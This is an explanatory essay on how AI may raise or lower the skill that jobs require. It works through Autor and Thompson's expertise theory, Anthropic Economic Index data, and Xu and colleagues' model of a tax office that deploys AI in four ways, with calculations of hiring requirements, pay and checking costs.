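So far these are correlations, and tasks can disappear for reasons unrelated to machines. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which computers were especially likely to take over. Routine tasks made up about half of all tasks in 1977 and two-thirds of those that later disappeared. Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if it lost all its 1977 routine tasks. The average would fall if those tasks required more expertise than the rest of the job, and rise if they required less.

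Pay followed this prediction in both directions. It grew about 5% more in an occupation that stood to gain one standard deviation of expertise. This helps explain the old puzzle of why computers reduced employment in routine occupations without consistently reducing pay there.

The test's evidence on employment is weaker. Across all the occupations in the test, employment hardly responded. A clear effect, a fall of about 16% for each standard deviation, appears only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations in which employment collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and milling machines. Excluding them is reasonable for testing this theory, which assumes that every job contains some work that machines can't do. But it makes the result less useful for predicting what AI will do to a given job, because the theory doesn't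 cover jobs that more or less disappear.

### Applying the theory to Claude

Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how people use its AI model, Claude. For the January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) tried a version of Autor and Thompson's exercise. They matched a million Claude conversations from one week in November 2025 to tasks in O*NET, and asked what would remain of each job without the tasks people bring to Claude.

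O*NET doesn't list the education that each task requires, so the team trained a statistical model to estimate it from the task's wording, using the known education levels of whole occupations. The model can find a demanding task inside a less demanding job. Legal secretaries typically have 12 years of schooling, but the model estimates 17.7 years for searching for court decisions relevant to a case, because that task resembles what lawyers and paralegals do.

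Tasks that appeared in conversations with Claude needed 14.4 years of education on average, compared with 13.2 years for all tasks in the economy. Appel and colleagues removed these tasks from each occupation and averaged the education needed for the rest. In most occupations, the average fell. The economy-wide gap alone could not show this, because it could exist without any job becoming simpler. For example, if Claude did a random half of lawyers' tasks and none of cleaners' tasks, the tasks it did would need far more education than average, but the lawyers' remaining work would be as demanding as before.

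Technical writers, for example, would no longer analyse developments in a field to decide what needs revising (18.7 years), but would still draw sketches (13.6 years). Travel agents would no longer plan tour packages (13.5 years), but would still print tickets (12.0 years) and collect payment (11.5 years). Real estate managers, by contrast, would keep the tasks that need more expertise. Claude covers their sales records and rent comparisons, at just under 13 years each, which leaves them to secure loans, negotiate with architects and meet boards.

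Appel and colleagues write that Autor and Thompson's theory might predict more travel agents and technical writers at lower pay, and fewer real estate managers at higher pay. They also cite Webb, who found that both employment and wages fell in occupations whose tasks matched patents for automating technology. Anthropic (2026) says in *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, a summary of the same edition, that it is "not necessarily predicting" deskilling, partly because the labour market could adjust in ways the calculation does not include.

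The next edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), covered a week in February 2026 and reports that use had spread to lower-paid tasks. The average hourly wage for the tasks in these conversations, based on what American workers who do them earn, fell from $49.30 to $47.90. This was mainly because people asked more questions about things like sports results and the weather, and because coding shifted from the chat website to more automated tools.

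This spread does not mean that Claude had started taking over the simpler parts of jobs. The $47.90 figure depends on how often people bring each task to Claude, but the deskilling calculation only considers whether a task appears at all. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier ones, so repeating the calculation would probably have given a similar answer.

### Using AI for a task and removing it from the job

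People often still do the tasks they use Claude for, though the deskilling calculation assumes they don't. In the November 2025 sample, the team classed 52% of conversations on the chat website as augmentation, in which the user learns something, asks for feedback or works through the task with Claude, and 45% as automation. Less than half of the conversations were for work. A conversation matched to a teacher's task of giving a lecture may well come from a student, and the teacher still has to give the lecture.

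Claude also failed fairly often. By its own assessment, it succeeded in about 67% of the conversations on the website. Its success rate was slightly lower on tasks that need a college education than on the simplest ones. Appel and colleagues suggest that this could make experts more valuable, because somebody has to judge whether the output is right. Checking would then be a new expert task that the calculation leaves out. These figures predate several stronger models, so the success rate and the list of tasks Claude can do will have changed.

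Even when AI replaces the worker, counting tasks can be misleading because some take much more time than others. Claude covered only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers, but one of them, reading documents and typing in the data, takes up most of their day. It covered half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory work they spend the most time on.

Years of education are also a doubtful measure of expertise. Appel and colleagues give the example of an electrician connecting wires to circuit breakers, which their method rates as a low-education task. Autor and Thompson would call it expert work, and their word-based score puts electricians above roughly three-quarters of all workers. Appel and colleagues' method also counts teachers as deskilled when AI takes over grading, advising students and writing grant applications, because the remaining work of teaching in person and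 managing a classroom is rated as needing less education. That work might require just as much expertise.

Measuring expertise by schooling undervalues what people learn on the job, while measuring it by rare words overvalues jargon. Because AI is currently better at text than at wiring a building, the choice of measure could determine whether AI seems to take over the hard part of a job or the easy part.

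### Do the remaining tasks stay together?

Both exercises also assume that the tasks AI doesn't take over remain one job. Autor and Thompson call it "self-evidently plausible" that jobs combine tasks requiring different levels of expertise, but they don't explain why jobs do so. Their example is a professional who files her own travel expenses. The task doesn't require her expertise, but only she knows why she took the taxi. Where that kind of knowledge is difficult to pass on, it makes sense for one person to do both the hard and the easy tasks.

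A firm can split the job if doing so costs little. Suppose software takes over the bookkeeper's filing, leaving tasks at levels 2 to 5. The firm could give levels 2 and 3 to an assistant and levels 4 and 5 to an accountant. The assistant's job would require less expertise than the old one. The accountant's would require as much as before, but with no easy work left. The theory predicts higher pay for one kind of worker, but the firm now has two kinds. The bank that introduced cheque imaging split up the remaining work on one floor and combined it on another.

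Autor and Thompson's results can't show how often this happens. If a firm moves a task from clerks to a cheaper assistant, the task disappears from the clerks' official job description, just as it would if a computer had taken it over. The results are consistent with jobs mostly staying intact, but they don't test whether jobs do.

### When AI makes the task itself easier

In Autor and Thompson's theory, a machine either does a task or plays no part in it. Generative AI often helps a worker do the task instead. The support agents, for example, still answered customers themselves, but their AI assistant made it easier for beginners to do this well.

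Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, build a model that includes this possibility. AI can augment a task, which here means making every worker faster at it by the same proportion. It can automate the task. Or it can "simplify" the task by lowering the skill it requires, which helps weaker workers most. (Most writers would call both the first and the third augmentation.)

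Their model also replaces the strict entry barrier with a gradual penalty, so a worker who lacks some of the skill a task requires can still do it, but less well. Skills and requirements are scored from 1 to 7, and productivity at the task is multiplied by exp(−0.044 × gap²), where the gap is how far the worker's skill falls short of the requirement. Althoff and Reichardt estimated the 0.044 from the wages, jobs and test scores of Americans whom a survey has followed since 1979.

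A worker one step short of the expertise a task requires loses about 4% of her productivity at that task, a worker two steps short loses 16%, and a worker three steps short loses 33%. If AI lowers the requirement by one step, the worker three steps short becomes about 25% more productive at the task, the worker one step short becomes about 4% more productive, and anyone who already met the requirement gains nothing. Simplification therefore narrows the differences between workers and opens demanding jobs to people who would previously have done them badly.

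Althoff and Reichardt used several language models to estimate, for each of 19,530 tasks in O*NET, how much time AI would save, whether it could do at least 90% of the task alone, and how much skill the task would require with and without it. In a scenario of moderate AI progress, AI saves about a quarter of workers' time on average and can automate 22% of tasks. The most common change in a skill requirement is a fall of one step.

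The model then predicts that average wages rise by 28% in the long run and that the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24%. Without simplification, wage inequality would instead rise slightly. Althoff and Reichardt first assume that everyone adopts AI at no cost. When they add adoption costs, which they estimate to be highest for the workers who learn most slowly, the average wage gain shrinks to 0.3%, but the wage ratio still falls by 15%.

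They reproduce Autor and Thompson's pattern, in which the occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls most. The cause in their model is different. Removing tasks from a job has little effect on relative pay, because the tasks that AI automates are usually about as demanding as the ones it leaves. Nearly all of the change in relative pay comes from tasks that stay in the job and become easier. If this is right, whether AI takes the hard or the easy part of a job matters less than Autor and Thompson's history suggests. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the models treat entry into an occupation. Removing the hardest task matters much more if it was keeping people out altogether than if they could already do it slightly worse.

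The model also links the skill a job requires to the skill its workers have. It assumes that people learn from tasks somewhat beyond them, so they learn less when AI makes tasks easier. In the moderate scenario, the average worker's verbal skill falls from 3.58 to 3.34 on the seven-point scale, and technical skill falls from 3.40 to 3.23. These declines follow from how Althoff and Reichardt model learning, so they are not evidence that AI makes people less skilled.

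The obvious weakness of this method is that it relies on language models to judge what AI can do. Althoff and Reichardt compared the models' answers with ratings by human experts and found reasonable agreement, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the tasks of economists. They also scored job advertisements with a version of Autor and Thompson's word measure. Before 2022, the scores showed no unusual trend in occupations that the language models predicted AI would simplify. Afterwards, the expertise in those occupations' advertisements fell relative to other occupations, and by early 2026 it was 0.4 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of predicted simplification.

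That is the most direct evidence here that generative AI is lowering skill requirements, and the timing fits. But it depends on the wording of job advertisements, which could have changed for other reasons, for instance because employers now use AI to write them.

Althoff and Reichardt also point to radiologists. Between 2016 and 2024, as AI tools spread through American radiology departments, the number of radiologists grew by 23%, compared with 10% for all workers, while radiologists' pay grew more slowly than average. Simplification predicts this combination, but it is hard to accept as the explanation here because radiologists still need a medical degree and years of specialist training, so less skilled workers can't have entered the profession and held down its pay.

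Althoff and Reichardt keep the bundle of tasks in each job fixed, as Autor and Thompson do, and name this as a limitation. Neither model allows a firm to give easier cases to juniors with AI and send only the hardest to an expert.

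## How can the same AI raise hiring standards in one firm and lower them in another?

In most offices, a junior who gets stuck can ask someone senior. Autor and Thompson's theory leaves this out by assuming that a worker who can't do a job's hardest task can't do the job at all. If workers can escalate problems they can't solve to an expert, the employer has to decide how much those workers need to know. People who know more cost more to employ, but they ask for help less often. AI can change both the cost of knowledge and the cost of asking for help, so it can raise or lower the requirements for new hires.

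Xu and colleagues modeled this decision. The March 2026 version of their paper compares four ways of deploying the same AI and finds that one raises the requirement and three lower it. An earlier version, from June 2025, focused on AI that helps workers with problems beyond their own knowledge, and concluded that firms would lower the requirement as AI became more capable or reliable. The newer version reaches the opposite conclusion for AI that does workers' routine tasks.

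### A tax office without AI

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Garicano (2000) explained why firms might organise work this way. It takes effort to match a problem with someone who knows how to solve it. A firm can avoid much of that effort if production workers learn to solve the easiest and most common problems and specialists handle the rest. Production workers then don't have to learn everything, but specialists have to spend time answering their questions.

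Suppose a tax office employs juniors, who prepare the returns, and partners, who know how to handle any return. Difficulty runs from 0, for someone with one salary and nothing else, to 1, for the hardest return the office sees. Returns of every difficulty are equally common, and nobody knows how hard one is until a junior starts on it. A junior's knowledge, x, is the difficulty of the hardest return she can prepare alone. If x is 0.4, she can prepare 40% of returns without help. For the other 60%, she asks a partner to explain the solution and then prepares the return herself.

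Xu and colleagues assume that a person with knowledge x earns

w + kx²/2

where w is the pay for a unit of working time, however little the person knows, and k is the knowledge premium, which sets how much extra the firm pays for knowledge. Because x is squared, each further step of knowledge costs more than the one before. If k is 0.8, going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.012 to a junior's pay, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.068. Partners have knowledge of 1, so they earn w + k/2.

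A junior prepares one return per unit of time, and a finished return brings in 1 unit of money. All amounts of money are therefore fractions of what a return is worth, and all times are fractions of how long a junior takes to prepare one. Each question takes up tc of a partner's time. Since juniors ask about a share 1 − x of the returns, the office needs (1 − x)tc partners for every junior. Its profit per return is

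1 − (w + kx²/2) − (w + k/2)(1 − x)tc

which is the value of the return, minus the junior's pay, minus the cost of the partners' time.

To find the best requirement, suppose the office hires juniors who know slightly more. Per unit of extra knowledge, a junior's pay goes up by kx, and the cost of partners goes down by (w + k/2)tc. The saving is always the same, but the extra pay grows with x, so the office should raise its requirement until the two are equal:

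kx = (w + k/2)tc

Solving for x gives the best requirement without AI, which can be written x0:

x0 = (k + 2w)tc / 2k

With w = 0.25, k = 0.8 and tc = 0.5, a partner earns 0.65 and a question to a partner costs 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. Extra knowledge costs 0.8x, which equals 0.325 when x is 0.406. The office should therefore hire juniors who can prepare about 41% of returns alone. Each earns 0.316, the partners cost 0.193 per return, and the office keeps 0.491.

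The requirement is higher when questions take up more of the partners' time, and lower when knowledge is expensive. This suggests that technologies can have opposite effects. In *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2009) found that computer-aided design and manufacturing tools went with more autonomy for production workers, while communication technologies such as data networks reduced it. Autonomy differs from knowledge, but the formula implies something similar about networks. If questions take up less of the partners' time, tc falls, and the firm can manage with workers who know less.

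### Someone has to check

AI sometimes produces confident answers that are wrong. In the model, this happens with probability h each time the firm uses the AI. An error can cost a firm far more than the task was worth, so Xu and colleagues assume that somebody checks every output. They mention lawyers who faced a $5,000 penalty for filing court documents with case citations the AI had invented.

A junior can check the AI's work on a tax return that she could have prepared herself, but if the return is beyond her, only a partner can tell whether the AI got it right. Who checks the work therefore depends on which problems the AI handles.

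The example uses these values for all four deployments:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w | Pay for a unit of working time, before any premium for knowledge | 0.25 |
| k | Knowledge premium | 0.8 |
| tc | Expert time to answer one question | 0.5 |
| tv | Time to check one AI output | 0.4 |
| tr | Worker time to redo a task the AI got wrong | 0.8 |
| h | Share of AI outputs that are wrong | 0.1 |
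| r | AI capability, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

Xu and colleagues use the first five values, which don't describe a real firm, to illustrate part of the model. An error rate of 10% is plausible. The paper cites a 2024 test in which leading AI tools for legal research made things up more than 17% of the time, although newer tools may do better.

### AI that does the workers' easy tasks

In worker-level automation, the AI handles every task up to difficulty r by itself. The juniors do the harder ones, check everything the AI produces and redo what it gets wrong. An AI with a capability of 0.5 prepares the easier half of the returns.

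This saves the juniors time, though less than half of it. They still prepare the other half of the returns. Checking a return from the AI takes 0.4, and redoing one in ten at 0.8 each adds 0.08 on average, so every return the AI prepares still takes 0.48 of a junior's time. The office now needs

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.74

juniors per return instead of 1. In symbols, this is L = 1 − r + (tv + h × tr)r, where L stands for labour. Profit becomes

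1 − (w + kx²/2)L − (w + k/2)(1 − x)tc

The last part, the cost of the partners, has the same formula as before. Juniors have to check the AI's returns, so the office must hire people who could prepare those returns without a partner's help. There are fewer juniors, but they still need help with a share 1 − x of all the returns.

The requirement then rises for two reasons. One is that knowledge has become cheaper per return. Hiring juniors who know slightly more still saves the same amount of partner time, but the office pays the premium to only 0.74 of a junior per return. The extra cost is now kxL, and setting it equal to the saving gives

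x = x0 / L = 0.406 / 0.74 = 0.549

A junior who no longer prepares simple salary returns gets through more of the difficult ones in a week. She uses her knowledge of rental income or foreign pensions more often, so it makes sense for the office to pay for more of that knowledge.

The other reason is that juniors have to check the AI's work, so they must know at least as much as the AI can do (x ≥ r). The full requirement is therefore x0 / L or r, whichever is higher, up to a maximum of 1.

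In the example, the floor alone would raise the requirement from 0.406 to 0.5, but the cheaper knowledge raises it to 0.549, so the floor has no effect. The floor also has no effect if the AI is less capable. If r is 0.3, juniors already know enough to check everything, but the requirement still rises to 0.481. In this office, the floor sets the requirement only when the AI's capability is above about 0.58. If r is 0.7, the lower labour cost would justify a requirement of only 0.639, but juniors have to know 0.7 to do the checking.

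In Autor and Thompson's theory, automating a job's easiest task doesn't change how much a worker needs to know, because the hardest task determines that. But the tax office never required its juniors to manage the hardest returns. How much they should know always depended on cost, which automation changes. Xu and colleagues also contrast their explanation with older theories of automation, in which a machine takes over routine tasks and leaves workers with harder ones. In their explanation, workers have to check the routine tasks after the machine does them.

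The office gains from adopting the AI because a return takes an average of 0.48 units of time with it, compared with 1 unit by hand. Checking and redoing a return that the AI gets wrong takes 1.2 units, longer than preparing it by hand, but this happens only once in ten returns. The office would break even at an error rate of about 72%, or 75% if the AI did only tasks that the juniors already knew how to do, since the office would not have to pay for better checkers. These figures are implausibly high, mainly because the model assumes that checkers never miss an error.

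In some firms the requirement keeps rising until juniors need the same skills as partners. Suppose a question takes 0.8 of a partner's time instead of 0.5, and a check takes 0.5. Without AI, the requirement is 0.65. Once the AI can do about 83% of the tasks with a 10% error rate, the best requirement is 1, which means the firm employs only people who can solve every task.

### AI that extends what workers can do

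In worker-level augmentation, the junior still works on every return, but the AI makes suggestions as she goes. It closes a share r of the gap between what she knows and what there is to know, so she can deal with problems up to

x + r(1 − x)

If r is 0.5, a junior with knowledge of 0.2 can reach 0.6, while one with knowledge of 0.8 can reach 0.9. The weaker worker gains more, as in several experiments with AI assistants.

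When a return is beyond the junior's own knowledge, she can't tell whether the AI's suggestions are right. A partner has to check the return and, if there is an error, explain how to correct it. Without the AI, the partner would give a full explanation, which takes 0.5 of the partner's time. With the AI, the check takes 0.4 and the occasional explanation adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The total is 0.45, so the AI saves only a tenth of the partner's time on these returns.

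This applies to half of the returns the junior couldn't manage alone. The rest are too hard even with the AI's help, and the partner explains them as before. On average, a return beyond the junior's knowledge takes

0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.475

of a partner's time. That average is the part in square brackets in the formula for the new requirement:

x = (k + 2w)[r × tv + (1 + r × h − r)tc] / 2k

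The part outside the brackets, (k + 2w) / 2k, is 0.8125, and 0.8125 × 0.475 = 0.386.

The office still pays the knowledge premium to one full junior per return, because a person still works on every return. But filling a gap in her knowledge now costs slightly less, so the office requires a little less knowledge. If a check took 0.1 instead of 0.4, the requirement would fall much further, to 0.264.

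Augmentation saves the partner time only if checking and correcting take less time than explaining from the start. The error rate h must therefore be below 1 − tv/tc, which is 0.2 in the example. The actual rate of 0.1 is low enough, but the margin is far narrower than in worker-level automation, where a check replaced the work of preparing a whole return, which took twice as long as the conversation it replaces here.

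### AI that answers in place of the expert

An office can also leave the juniors' work as it is and let them ask an AI like McKinsey's Lilli their questions. In this deployment, called expert-level automation, the AI can answer questions up to difficulty r, and harder ones still go to a partner. A partner checks each return that a junior prepares with the AI's guidance, because the junior is again working beyond her own knowledge.

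Each of these returns takes 0.45 of a partner's time, the same figure as under worker-level augmentation, compared with 0.5 for a question the partner answers in person. The formula is simpler:

x = (k + 2w)(tv + h × tc) / 2k

This gives 0.8125 × 0.45 = 0.366. If the office hires juniors who know slightly less, a few more returns go to the AI because the juniors can't do them alone. Each of these returns costs the office less than a question used to, so the office can afford more of them.

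A question-answering system that can handle problems up to difficulty 0.5 has the same limit whichever junior uses it. Under worker-level augmentation, a junior who knows more can solve harder problems with the same assistant.

Adoption again requires an error rate below 0.2, but the AI must also be capable enough to be worth asking. The minimum is

(k + 2w)(h × tc + tc + tv) / 4k

or 0.386 in the example, and the AI's 0.5 is above it. That minimum is slightly lower than the 0.406 the juniors know already. An AI with a capability of 0.4 would be useless to them, because they could answer every question it can. The office could still gain a little by adopting it, but only if it then hired juniors with knowledge of 0.366 and let the AI make up part of the difference. In such a case, a lower hiring standard is the whole reason to adopt the AI.

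### AI that speeds up the expert

In expert-level augmentation, juniors bring their questions to a partner as before, and the partner uses AI to find the relevant rules or draft an answer. This cuts the time per question by a share r. If the AI makes a mistake, the partner has to work the answer out by hand, which takes the full tc. The average question therefore takes (1 − r + h)tc of the partner's time, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in the example, and the requirement becomes

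x = (k + 2w)(1 − r + h)tc / 2k

which is 0.8125 × 0.3 = 0.244. Asking has become so cheap that the office can hire people who need help with three-quarters of the returns.

This is the largest fall of the three, partly because Xu and colleagues' model includes no separate time for checking, even though the partner is the one who notices the AI's mistakes. Adoption is worthwhile whenever h is below r, and here h is 0.1 and r is 0.5. Otherwise the AI has the same effect as any improvement in communication. A better telephone system that cut the time per question from 0.5 to 0.3 would lower the requirement by the same amount.

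### Whose time does the AI save?

The table compares the four results. "Expert time saved" is how much partner time the office saves for each additional return a junior can manage alone.

| Deployment | Who checks | Worker time per return | Expert time saved | Requirement | Worker's pay | Profit per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nobody | 1 | 0.5 | 0.406 | 0.316 | 0.491 |
| AI does workers' easy tasks | Workers | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.371 | 0.579 |
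| AI extends workers' abilities | Experts | 1 | 0.475 | 0.386 | 0.310 | 0.501 |
| AI answers in place of experts | Experts | 1 | 0.45 | 0.366 | 0.303 | 0.495 |
| AI speeds up experts | Experts | 1 | 0.3 | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.579 |

Each requirement equals 0.8125 times the expert time saved, divided by the worker time, so whether AI raises or lowers it depends on whose time the AI saves. If AI saves workers' time on tasks they can do without help, the firm needs fewer workers and requires each to know more. If it reduces the expert time needed to help with difficult problems, a worker's own knowledge of the answer is worth less to the firm, and the requirement falls.

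The sizes of the changes are not comparable across deployments, because a capability of 0.5 means half of all tasks in one and half of the time per question in another. But Xu and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, worker-level automation raises the requirement and the other deployments lower it for any values at which adoption pays.

Before AI, an applicant with knowledge of 0.45 would have qualified at the tax office. If the office has the AI prepare the simple returns, it turns her down, but if it gives its juniors an AI assistant, she knows more than the job requires. Xu and colleagues accordingly advise firms that automate to ask new recruits for more technical knowledge, so that the recruits can spot subtle errors, and suggest that firms that augment can consider people who lack specialised training. They also regard the recent fall in junior employment at firms that use AI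 as consistent with automation.

Adoption raises profit in all four deployments, but only slightly in two of them. The office gains 0.010 per return when the AI extends the juniors' abilities and 0.004 when it answers their questions. The basic model leaves out the price of the AI, and a licence costing 1% of the value of a return would eliminate both gains.

The example also shows that a firm may have little reason to adjust its hiring standard quickly. An office that gave its juniors the AI assistant but kept its old requirement of 0.406 would lose less than 0.0002 per return. An office that automated the simple returns would have to raise its requirement to 0.5 to get the checking done, but raising it further to 0.549 would add less than 0.001. Only the office whose partners used AI would lose a noticeable amount, about 0.011, by keeping the old requirement. With numbers like these, the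 need for competent checkers is a stronger reason to change hiring than the small savings from adjusting how much juniors know. The model is better at predicting the direction in which standards should move than whether a particular firm will change them.

### What happens as the AI improves

AI can improve by becoming more capable or by making fewer errors. Here is the requirement in the same tax office after each kind of improvement:

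| Deployment | Original example | Capability 0.7 instead of 0.5 | Error rate 5% instead of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does workers' easy tasks | 0.549 | 0.700 | 0.564 |
| AI extends workers' abilities | 0.386 | 0.378 | 0.376 |
| AI answers in place of experts | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.345 |
| AI speeds up experts | 0.244 | 0.163 | 0.223 |

Most of these changes continue in the direction the requirement had already moved, but two of the results are less obvious.

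More reliable automation raises the knowledge requirement for juniors. They still check every return, so they still need to know enough to do the work the AI can do, but they spend less time redoing it. When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the office needs 0.72 juniors per return instead of 0.74. Because it pays the knowledge premium to fewer people, it can afford to require more knowledge of each, and the requirement rises from 0.549 to 0.564.

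The effect is small, and it disappears when the floor sets the requirement. With a capability of 0.7, juniors need knowledge of 0.7 to check the AI's work, regardless of whether its error rate is 10% or 5%. The result also assumes that the firm keeps checking everything, however rarely it finds an error.

The other unexpected result is that once the office has adopted the AI that answers juniors' questions, a more capable version does not change how much juniors need to know to be hired. The office should hire juniors with knowledge of 0.366 whether the AI can answer half of all possible questions or nine-tenths of them.

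Improving the AI so that it can handle returns up to difficulty 0.9 instead of 0.5 doesn't change how much the junior needs to know, because that depends on the returns just beyond her ability. If she knew slightly less, a few more returns at a difficulty of about 0.36 would go to the AI, and each would take 0.45 of a partner's time to check and correct. This is the same for both AIs, since both can handle returns at 0.36. The better AI raises profit by saving the partners some time on returns between 0.5 and 0.9, but those were already far too hard for the junior.

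The requirement therefore falls from 0.406 to 0.366 when the office adopts the AI, and then stays there. With worker-level augmentation, what the assistant can help with depends on how much the junior knows. If she knows slightly less, the limit of what she can do with its help also drops, and a partner has to explain a few more returns in full. That limit drops less when the assistant is more capable, so the requirement keeps falling as the assistant improves.

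That second result holds only if the AI becomes more capable without becoming more reliable. Fewer errors lower the requirement, as the table shows, because each answer needs less correcting. Xu and colleagues treat the two kinds of improvement as separate partly because more capable models have sometimes made at least as many errors as weaker ones. In an appendix, they assume instead that errors become rarer as capability grows. The requirement for juniors who ask the AI their questions then keeps falling as the AI improves.

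### A lower bar for new hires

Deskilling in this model means that the firm requires less knowledge of new hires, while existing workers keep what they know. A junior with knowledge of 0.406 can still prepare 41% of the returns by herself after the office adopts an AI assistant. But the office no longer finds all of that knowledge worth paying for, and would hire someone who knew a little less for slightly lower pay.

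Upskilling likewise means that the firm hires people who already know more, not that it trains anyone. The office that automates its simple returns hires about three such people for every four juniors it had before. Each earns 17% more than the old juniors did, but people with knowledge between 0.406 and 0.549 no longer qualify. A higher skill requirement can therefore hurt many of the people who used to meet it.

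The model also leaves out changes over time, so workers' knowledge stays fixed however long they work. In a real tax office, a junior who hears a partner explain the same rule ten times will probably learn it, while one who gets the answer from an AI assistant may or may not. Xu and colleagues warn that workers who rely on augmentation risk losing expertise, but they cite a different model for this, by Siderius and colleagues, in which reliance on AI can reduce what workers know.

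## Does that theory hold under other assumptions?

Parts of the theory do. Automating juniors' easy work reliably raises the hiring standard only if the juniors check the results, and AI assistants lower it only if they don't make juniors much faster at work they already know how to do. Xu and colleagues relaxed some other assumptions in their appendices. Both effects kept the same direction when the firm had to pay for more capable AI, and a firm that could choose how much its experts know would usually still hire experts who can solve everything. Most of the calculations below are not in their paper but use its formulas and the same tax office.

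### How much a firm uses AI

Xu and colleagues conclude that deployment design matters, not just adoption intensity, but their model has no variable for how many people use AI or how often. A firm in the model either uses the AI on every task the AI can do or doesn't adopt it at all. The model can therefore show that design matters, but not that it matters more than intensity.

The AI's capability is the closest thing to intensity in the model. If an office's AI could prepare half of all returns but the office let it prepare only the easiest 30%, its capability in the formulas would be 0.3. On this reading, the AI's design determines whether the requirement rises or falls, and intensity determines by how much. The requirement rises from 0.406 to 0.481 when the AI prepares 30% of returns, and to 0.549 when it prepares half. With AI that assists juniors or speeds up partners, the requirement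 falls further as the office uses it more. AI that answers juniors' questions is the exception, because letting it answer harder questions does not change the requirement.

This division doesn't hold when a firm mixes deployments. Suppose AI prepares the easiest 30% of returns and the partners also use AI to answer questions faster. Automating those returns cuts junior time per return by about 16% and pushes the requirement up, while the partners' AI pushes it down. If the partners' AI saves 10% of the time per question, after allowing for its errors, the requirement rises to 0.433. If it saves 20%, the requirement falls to 0.385. Whether the requirement rises or falls in a mixed firm can therefore depend on how heavily the firm uses each kind of AI.

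The requirement can be higher than this balance implies, because juniors have to check the AI's work. If the AI prepares the easier half of the returns and the partners' AI saves 40% of their time per question, cost alone would justify a requirement of only 0.329. But the juniors still have to check that half, so they need at least 0.5.

Heavier use can also change the design. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching roughly double after nine months. Pull requests tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half, and the company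 shifted much of the reviewing to AI.

Who checks the output is part of deployment design, and at this company it changed because people used AI so much. That makes it hard to treat design and intensity as separate causes. (The size of the effect on output is uncertain, since developers chose when to start using AI, and the more productive ones may simply have used it more.)

### Assistants that also save time

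In the basic model, an AI assistant lets a junior attempt harder returns but doesn't make her faster. Real assistants often speed people up as well, and Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which consultants with AI worked about 25% faster. In an appendix, the researchers let the assistant speed up work that the junior already knows how to do. The requirement still falls if the speedup is small, but it rises if the speedup is large, and the firm may then hire only people who can solve every problem.

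The assistant now saves juniors time on familiar returns, so a junior who is familiar with more returns benefits more from it. In the tax office, a small time saving is enough to reverse the result. Without any saving on familiar returns, the requirement falls from 0.406 to 0.386. Saving 4% of the time on those returns cancels the fall, and if the assistant makes them 25% faster to prepare, the requirement rises to 0.534.

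The result reverses so easily because this assistant saves the partners little time, since checking its work takes them almost as long as explaining the answer would. If a check took 0.1 units of time instead of 0.4, the assistant would have to save about a quarter of the time on familiar returns to cancel the fall.

So knowing that a firm uses AI for augmentation isn't enough to predict how the skill a job requires will change. The support agents with an AI assistant produced 15% more, but that figure combines faster work on familiar problems with help on unfamiliar ones, which have opposite effects on the skill required. Whose time the AI saves, and on which tasks, is a better guide.

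### If the partners do the checking

When AI does the easy tasks in the model, juniors check its work. Suppose the partners check it instead and correct any errors. The juniors then never see the easier half of the returns, and the office needs 0.5 juniors per return, compared with 0.74 when they do the checking. As before, having fewer juniors makes it worth paying for more knowledge in each, and the formula becomes

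x = x0 / (1 − r) = 0.406 / 0.5 = 0.8125

This is a larger rise than before, but the formula applies only if juniors know more than the AI can do. The office could instead hire juniors who know nothing about tax and have them ask a partner about every return they receive. Knowledge below 0.5 is useless to this office, because the AI prepares those returns and the partners check them. The office should therefore hire juniors who know either a lot or nothing.

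Knowledgeable juniors are the cheaper choice only if

x0 ≥ 2r(1 − r)

The right-hand side is 0.5 in the tax office, and x0 is 0.406, so the office should hire juniors who know nothing. The extra pay for knowledge and the cost of answering questions total 0.163 per return with these juniors and 0.193 with the knowledgeable ones. Changing who checks the AI's work therefore makes the knowledge requirement fall to zero instead of rising.

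A requirement of zero is unrealistic, and follows from the assumption that anyone can prepare a return once a partner has explained it. Still, it shows how much the original result depends on juniors doing the checking. Juniors who check easy returns must understand them, so the office can't hire complete beginners. If the AI's capability were below about 0.28, the office would raise its requirement even with partners checking, because juniors would still prepare many fairly easy returns themselves.

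This office would choose to have its juniors check the returns, because its profit per return is 0.579 when they check and 0.557 when the partners do. This assumes that partners take as long as juniors to check or redo a return. But a rule that a partner must sign off on every return could remove that choice.

### If people don't check everything

Xu and colleagues' rule that a person checks every AI output makes most sense where errors have serious consequences. They expect their predictions to work best in fields such as law, finance and software, where an answer is usually right or wrong, and less well for tasks such as writing advertising copy.

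If juniors checked only half of the AI's returns, the office would need 0.62 juniors per return and the requirement would rise to 0.655, again because there are fewer juniors to pay. If the office stopped checking entirely, it would face the same choice as when partners check, and would again do best with juniors who know nothing, provided it could accept the errors. The requirement can therefore rise as a firm cuts back on checking, then fall to zero when juniors stop checking.

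The company that He and colleagues studied did cut back:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Someone who approves without comment may have read the code carefully or not at all, so the 68% probably overstates how much code people checked.

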